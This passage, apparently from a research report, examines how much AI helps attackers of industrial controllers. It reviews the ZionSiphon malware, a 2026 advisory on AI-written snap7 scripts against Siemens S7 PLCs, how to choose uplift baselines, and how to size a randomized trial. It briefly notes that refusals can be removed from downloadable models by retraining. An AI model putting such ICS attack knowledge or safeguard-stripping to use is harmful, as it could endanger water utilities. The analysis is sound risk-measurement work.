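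The makers may not have needed the malware to work. It contains messages about attacking Israeli cities, and DomainTools suggests that it may have been intended partly to frighten people or to make its makers seem more capable than they were. The company also says someone may have added the messages to make Iran look responsible. If the aim was publicity, the malware's technical failure is weaker evidence of how much AI could help someone who wanted to cause damage.

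ZionSiphon is poor evidence that AI speeds up the development of industrial malware, though some commentators treated it as proof of what AI can do. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that AI had cut development "from months to days" and that ZionSiphon showed where this leads, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Malware Targets Unique Elements of Industrial Control Systems*. But ZionSiphon's code doesn't reveal how long it took to write, and because the program is broken, its development time isn't comparable with that of working malware.

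### The Siemens advisory and Siemens' response

On August 19, 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers are using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers. The warning covers five product families, from the old S7-200 to the current S7-1500, including versions that run safety systems. The attackers disguise the scripts, which use the snap7 library, as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies say the scripts can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and control logic.

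The five agencies' advisory describes attackers reading and writing data on controllers. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying facilities and testing methods on particular controller models to prepare for later disruption. They list possible consequences, such as damaged equipment, but don't report that any has occurred. Some headlines suggested more than the advisory describes. Smart Industry said in its headline that criminals had used AI-generated code to "crack" the controllers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) also presented the activity as attacks.

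A Siemens spokesperson said in TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026) that the company had "not identified increased attack levels or unknown vulnerabilities" in its industrial products. Jon Braley, who directs threat intelligence for two industry groups that share information about attacks, had not heard of any specific attacks from members. These statements are consistent with a campaign still in reconnaissance. They are weak evidence that no campaign existed, because an operator could easily overlook a script that resembles monitoring software.

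The agencies claimed that attackers need dramatically less expertise and time to exploit existing vulnerabilities, which is consistent with Siemens' point that the advisory contained no new ones. A Siemens spokesman accepted part of the agencies' claim when he confirmed to Smart Industry that the "new techniques" in the company's statement referred at least partly to AI-generated code.

Each side also had a reason for its emphasis. The agencies wanted owners to disconnect exposed controllers quickly. Siemens had a commercial interest in making clear that the problem was how customers had configured its products, not a newly discovered flaw.

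How much AI helped these attackers remains unknown. The agencies use the word "dramatically" in a general note about AI, not in a finding about this group, and they give no figure for it. They don't compare the attackers with people who lacked AI or publish their evidence that AI wrote the scripts. Five agencies are unlikely to have made that claim without any basis, and they may have evidence they can't disclose, such as information from an AI company or files from a captured server. But outsiders can't check the claim or see how much of the work the attackers did themselves.

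AI's likely effect depends on the attacker's programming skill. With snap7, a competent programmer could probably write a script to read data from an older S7 controller in a day or less, and AI would save them some hours. Someone who can't program might never finish without help, so "dramatically" could be accurate for them. The attackers' scripts could do less on the newer S7-1200 and S7-1500 than the advisory implies, unless the attackers got past snap7's limits on those models.

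Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Smart Industry that attackers had targeted Siemens controllers for years, and that the notable change was how fast they could now build their own reconnaissance tools. His comment leaves open whether they now need less expertise.

Siemens' later publications add little to the August warning. On December 4, 2026, its security bulletin on threats to industrial systems still listed the advisory as the most recent event. The bulletin refers to a "potential active threat", whereas the agencies had called it "not a theoretical risk" but an active threat. In late November, the news page of Siemens' security team reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in another product, Siemens Software Center, but had no item on the S7 campaign. Since Siemens does announce such findings, the absence of one suggests, but only slightly because a utility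 may not tell the manufacturer about an attack, that it had not confirmed a damaging attack.

### Why incidents are a poor measure of uplift

In these cases, AI mostly helped with tasks that public material already covered, and the results were modest. This pattern may be partly due to how investigators learned of the cases.

| Case | AI's contribution | Already public? | Known result | Evidence of AI use |
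|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberAv3ngers (2024) | Facts about equipment, help with scripts | Yes | Unknown | Accounts that OpenAI found after a tip-off |
| Monterrey (2026) | Tools for the office network, recognition of an industrial gateway | The techniques and product documentation were, the network's layout was not | Office network compromised, gateway logins failed | The attacker's own files |
| ZionSiphon (2025 sample) | Possibly code and water-treatment vocabulary | General vocabulary was, but the file names were invented | The malware did not work as intended | Inference from the code |
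| Siemens S7 (2026) | Scripts built on an open library | Yes, according to the agencies | Reconnaissance and testing | Not published |

Clumsy use of AI is easier to detect than skilled use. Dragos suspected that a language model was used to write ZionSiphon because the malware looked for software that doesn't exist. If its makers had checked the software names against a real plant, the malware would have been more dangerous and Dragos would have had less reason to suspect AI. An engineer who asks a model for a script, corrects it and tests it may produce code that looks like any other engineer's.

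The file collections that analysts search for malware can add to this bias. Dragos regularly finds attack tools for industrial systems there, many of which don't work. An attacker with a working tool for a particular plant has good reason not to upload it, since that would alert defenders. The victim may never find the file or may keep it private.

AI companies can see uses of AI that leave no trace in the finished code, but only on their own services. OpenAI found the CyberAv3ngers accounts through a tip-off, and other groups may have asked similar questions without anyone reporting them. If an attacker runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer, no AI company sees the conversation.

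The distortion could be large. Suppose 100 groups use AI against industrial targets and 20 succeed. If investigators find evidence of AI in half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will know of 40 failures and two successes. They might then conclude that fewer than 5% of such attacks succeed, when the true figure is 20%.

Investigators are more likely to look into a successful attack, such as one that floods a pumping station, than a failed login. But they can confirm an attack without learning whether the attackers used AI. After the water-system lockouts of July 2026, investigators found controllers with changed passwords, which would look the same whether a person or a model had written the attackers' software.

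Other errors exaggerate AI's role. Analysts may mistake a beginner's guesses for a model's, and attackers may claim to use AI to seem more capable. Public interest in the subject encourages such stories. OpenAI found that a hoax about the use of AI drew the most media interest of any deceptive activity among the case studies in its 2024 report. Security companies that sell protection against attacks that use AI also have a commercial reason to publicize them.

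Even a complete list of attacks made with and without AI would not fairly measure uplift, because the two groups of attackers would differ. Less skilled attackers may rely on AI more, so attackers who use AI could succeed less often on average than those who don't, even if AI helps everyone who uses it.

Following one group over time avoids some of these differences, and CyberAv3ngers is the nearest example. It attacked controllers in 2023, was asking ChatGPT for help by 2024, and is suspected of running the more ambitious campaign of 2026. But the group also had more than two years to learn, many rented servers, and a stronger motive because of a war. The improvement can't be credited to AI without knowing what the group would have achieved with those advantages alone.

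The Monterrey files show that a commercial model recognized an industrial gateway on a real victim's network without anyone asking it to look for one. A single well-documented incident is enough to prove that this is possible, but not to estimate how often a model would do it.

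## How uplift over public knowledge should be measured

Measuring uplift takes an experiment with people because real attacks don't provide fair comparisons. Researchers must first decide what participants without the new AI system may use instead, since that choice can affect the result more than the system does.

In this invented example, a company is about to release a new model, and researchers know how often novices could bring a test tank to a chosen water level with different kinds of help.

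| What the novice already has | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web, but no language models | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| The web and a freely downloadable model | 22% | 30% | 8 points |
| The web and a hired control engineer | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

The new model is the same in every row, so two analysts using different rows could do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree on whether it is dangerous or harmless.

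### The case for each baseline

Comparing a model with the web before language models shows how much generative AI has changed the total danger. A government needs that figure to decide how much to spend on protecting waterworks. The baseline also stays fixed, so results from different years can be compared. However, attackers are no longer limited to it. The baseline can also mean either the tools of a past year or today's web with AI blocked. These differ for industrial systems because today's web includes OT:ICEFALL and the public analyses of FrostyGoop, both published after 2021.

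A baseline that includes freely downloadable models shows what a company would achieve by withholding its new one, since attackers would still have the free models, which nobody can take back. But researchers should measure what people can do with a free model, not assume they get the most out of it, because a novice may not have a powerful enough computer or know how to set the model up.

Hired expertise is the right baseline for attackers with money. A state-backed group that can employ a control engineer gains little from a model that is less expert than the engineer. AI might still be cheaper, faster or more discreet, since an engineer could refuse the job or report it. This baseline is unrealistic for a novice acting alone and would hide most of the uplift.

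### When the baseline absorbs each new model

A serious objection to counting free models in the baseline is that if each new model joins the baseline for the next, the uplift measured at each step can look small while the total uplift grows large. In this invented series, every model becomes freely available before the next one arrives.

| What novices have | Success rate | Gain over no AI | Gain over the previous model |
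|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | | |
| First model | 12% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Second model | 20% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Third model | 29% | 24 points | 9 points |
| Fourth model | 38% | 33 points | 9 points |

A company that considers a gain of 10 points serious would never find one, although the novices' success rate has risen more than sevenfold.

Successive model releases together produce the whole increase in what attackers can do, and under a moving baseline each release makes the next easier to justify. Defenders of that baseline can reply that withholding the fourth model would still leave attackers with the third, which is true of each decision taken alone. The reply is weaker for models that run only on a company's own servers, because the company can restrict or withdraw them. Those models should not count as permanently available.

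Reporting both gains avoids most of the problem. The gain over the previous model helps developers decide whether to release the new one, and the gain over no AI helps waterworks decide how well they need to protect themselves.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a method for making such comparisons explicit. They define the marginal risk of an openly released model as the risk it adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They also allow for other baselines, including hypothetical ones. Their method has six steps, which could apply to a waterworks as follows:

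1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here, a novice with no budget wants to stop pumps that are reachable from the internet.
2. Describe the existing risk. The lockouts of July 2026 show that attackers can do this without needing AI.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as passwords, firewalls and staff who can run the pumps by hand.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, such as a higher success rate or more sites attacked.
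5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Taking the PLC off the internet would stop this novice with or without AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that owners will actually disconnect their PLCs.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis in six too incomplete to show an increased risk, though they did not consider those studies wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

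Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk when attackers used them to find software flaws, because attackers already had Metasploit and tools that feed a program unusual input until it fails. But that judgement dates from February 2024, and the researchers warned that writing malware needs a separate analysis. Sending ordinary commands to a PLC that accepts them from anyone is not quite the same as finding flaws or writing malware.

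Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on how many people try. If 100 people attempt an attack and 5% succeed, five attacks succeed. A model that leaves the success rate at 5% but encourages 300 people to try would triple the number of successful attacks to 15. A trial that assigns everyone the same task would show no uplift, because it measures only the success rate.

### How AI developers word the comparison

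OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a policy on dangerous capabilities, and each takes some account of what other companies have released.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly relies on a fixed baseline. To be tracked most closely, a risk must be "net new", meaning that people could not achieve the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without advanced AI. OpenAI says that scale, cost and the kind of attacker all count. Stopping an exposed pump was possible in 2021, so it is not new in itself. If AI let novices do what had previously taken an engineer, that could count as new. Those who think AI adds little and those who think it makes public material usable disagree largely about whether this has happened.

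OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons also compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools available in 2021. Its cybersecurity thresholds have no baseline year. A model reaches the "High" level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The "Critical" level depends on what a model can do against such targets with little or no human help. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level.

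These thresholds are a poor fit for equipment that is insecure by design, because attackers don't need new flaws or a way past strong protection. OpenAI also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could make small waterworks much easier to disrupt without causing harm on that scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* is more relevant because it includes models that "meaningfully assist" with stealthy industrial intrusions, though the company doesn't specify a baseline for comparison. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the wording may change.

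Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses different baselines for different decisions. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI". When Google decides whether to release the model, it also considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. The availability of similar models therefore doesn't affect whether a model reaches the threshold, but it can still justify a release.

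Anthropic also considers competitors in its decisions, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that when the company revised the policy in February 2026, it said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic's regular risk reports should be candid about models that are dangerous in absolute terms but add little to the danger from competitors' models. If they are, readers can see both how dangerous a model is and how much danger it adds.

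OpenAI sets the clearest limits on this kind of reasoning. It may relax its safeguards after another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race in which each company uses the other to justify weaker safeguards, but it does not stop the baseline for measuring uplift from rising.

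### A precedent from biology

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for a trial on controllers. Its results aren't evidence about controllers, because bench work depends more on manual skill than work on controllers does.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

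Several features of the trial would suit industrial equipment:

- The researchers blocked language models for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Only four people in that group reported using AI occasionally.
- The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.
- Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment.
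- The staff who scored the results did not know which group a sample came from.
- The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not choose a more favourable one afterwards.

The researchers also recorded partial progress, and those results differed from the main one. The group with language models had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In growing cells, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. This difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Reporting only who finished would have hidden these signs of a modest benefit.

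In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them. Both study groups did much worse than that on the full sequence, but the internet group grew cells more successfully than the researchers had expected. Expert guesses about what novices can do with PLCs, including Wetzels and colleagues' estimate for a teenager working on Modbus extensions, could be just as wrong in either direction.

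### A trial on isolated controllers

None of the 2026 experiments on industrial equipment randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. A company or government might have run such a trial on industrial control systems and kept it private. In cybersecurity more broadly, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) proposes a controlled study of people repairing software flaws with or without a language model. The researchers expect AI to save time but produce less secure repairs. That study would measure how AI affects defenders' work, so it could not replace a trial of attack skills.

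A sound trial would recruit novices and control engineers and randomly assign people within each group to use public sources with or without AI. A third group, of security professionals who know office networks but not PLCs, would be worth adding because the Monterrey intrusion suggests that AI may help such people recognize industrial targets.

Participants would work on a PLC connected to a simulated tank, on a network with no link to the internet or to any plant. They would look up sources and use the AI system on a separate computer. If the trial included AI agents that act on the PLC directly, they would have to connect through a monitored link that gives them access to nothing else.

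The tasks should require the same knowledge as an attack without being attacks themselves. Each of the five kinds of knowledge needs its own task and score.

| Kind of knowledge | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Where devices are | Find a fictional waterworks in invented scan results | Correct device, number of wrong guesses |
| How to communicate with them | Read the tank's level from the PLC | Whether the reading matches the simulation |
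| What flaws they have | Decide which published advisories apply to this PLC | Share of correct decisions |
| How control logic can be altered | Make a specified harmless change to the pump's program | Whether the program does what the task required |
| What a change does physically | Predict the effect of several changes, then hold the tank at a set level | Accuracy of the predictions, time at that level |

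All participants should start each task from the same point. In the biology trial, participants had to succeed at one task before they could attempt some of the others, which made it hard to tell what AI contributed to the later ones. Someone who can't connect to the PLC should therefore receive a working connection before the next task. A separate run without this help would show how many people can complete the whole sequence.

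The researchers should also record time, damaged equipment and expert help, which a success rate alone doesn't measure. For example, a participant who had made no progress for an hour could send a written question to an engineer, who would answer without knowing which group the participant was in. Two groups might succeed equally often, but one might need ten minutes of the engineer's time per person and the other three hours.

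*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and models working alone. A similar design for industrial control systems would show whether human involvement improves or worsens the model's performance. By comparison, PLCBench covered only models working alone, and Forescout covered only an expert with AI.

Researchers could compare the main baselines directly by adding one group that uses a freely downloadable model and another that works with a hired engineer. That would take many more participants.

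### How many people a trial needs

In an invented example, 4 of 40 novices complete the sequence using only public sources, and 10 of 40 complete it using public sources and AI.

*difference = 10/40 − 4/40 = 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points*

With groups this small, part of the difference could be luck. The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial:

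*standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90/40 + 0.25 × 0.75/40) = √0.00694 ≈ 0.083*

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

*0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.083 = about −1 to 31 percentage points*

The result is therefore compatible with AI slightly worsening performance, having no effect, or improving performance by more than 30 points. An interval that includes zero does not show that AI gave no uplift, and any report of the 15-point uplift should include the interval.

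Before starting, the researchers can calculate how many people they need to detect a difference of this size. A common aim is 80% power, meaning that a real difference of 15 points would produce a statistically significant result in 80% of trials. In the calculation, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 to the 80% power:

*people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.15²*

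*= 7.84 × 0.2775 / 0.0225 ≈ 97*

A trial with 40 people per group would have only about a 44% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a smaller difference, such as a rise from 10% to 15%, would take about 680 people per group.

The biology trial had too little statistical power, even though its plan was reasonable. Its researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the main result, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out either a large reduction or a considerable benefit. A small pilot with public sources alone would give researchers on industrial systems a first estimate of the baseline, though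 Hong and colleagues' pilot testing had made the biology tasks look easier than they were.

For engineers, the main measure would probably need to be completion time rather than success rate, because many would succeed with or without AI. Suppose they take an average of 10 hours without AI and 8 with it, with a standard deviation of about 3 hours. About 36 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Anyone who hasn't finished when the trial ends has no completion time, so the researchers should also report what share had finished by each hour.

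Separate scores also raise the chance of a false positive. If AI had no effect on any of five independent scores, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least one appeared significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers should name one main measure in advance and use the other scores to explain where AI helped.

### Known answers, refusals and ageing results

Kapoor and colleagues warn that benchmark results can be too optimistic if a language model saw the test's answers during training. This risk is large for industrial systems because the public record is the kind of text that developers train on. A model that correctly describes a flaw from Project Basecamp may only be recalling an advisory. To test discovery instead, researchers should label the PLC's values differently for each participant and keep the test program private. This also prevents the group without AI from finding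 the answers online.

As in PLCBench, refusals can make a model look less capable than it would be for a determined attacker. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, and considers even those results a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use a model. Researchers could test a model with and without refusals and report the difference as the effect of the safeguards. For a downloadable model, the result without refusals matters more because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

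People may also fail to use a model's full abilities, even when it never refuses. In the biology trial, 40% of the group with language models never uploaded an image for analysis, and heavier users were no more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues conclude that their results may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve and are not an estimate of the worst case.

Results about a particular model age quickly. Two new models appeared during the eight weeks of the biology trial, and the researchers gave participants access to both. By the time they published in February 2026, specialized biology tools with fewer errors were available. Each new round of testing should include at least a small new group without AI. Reusing the old group would save money, but later recruits might be better at using AI or know more about PLCs, which would make the new model look more helpful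 than it is.
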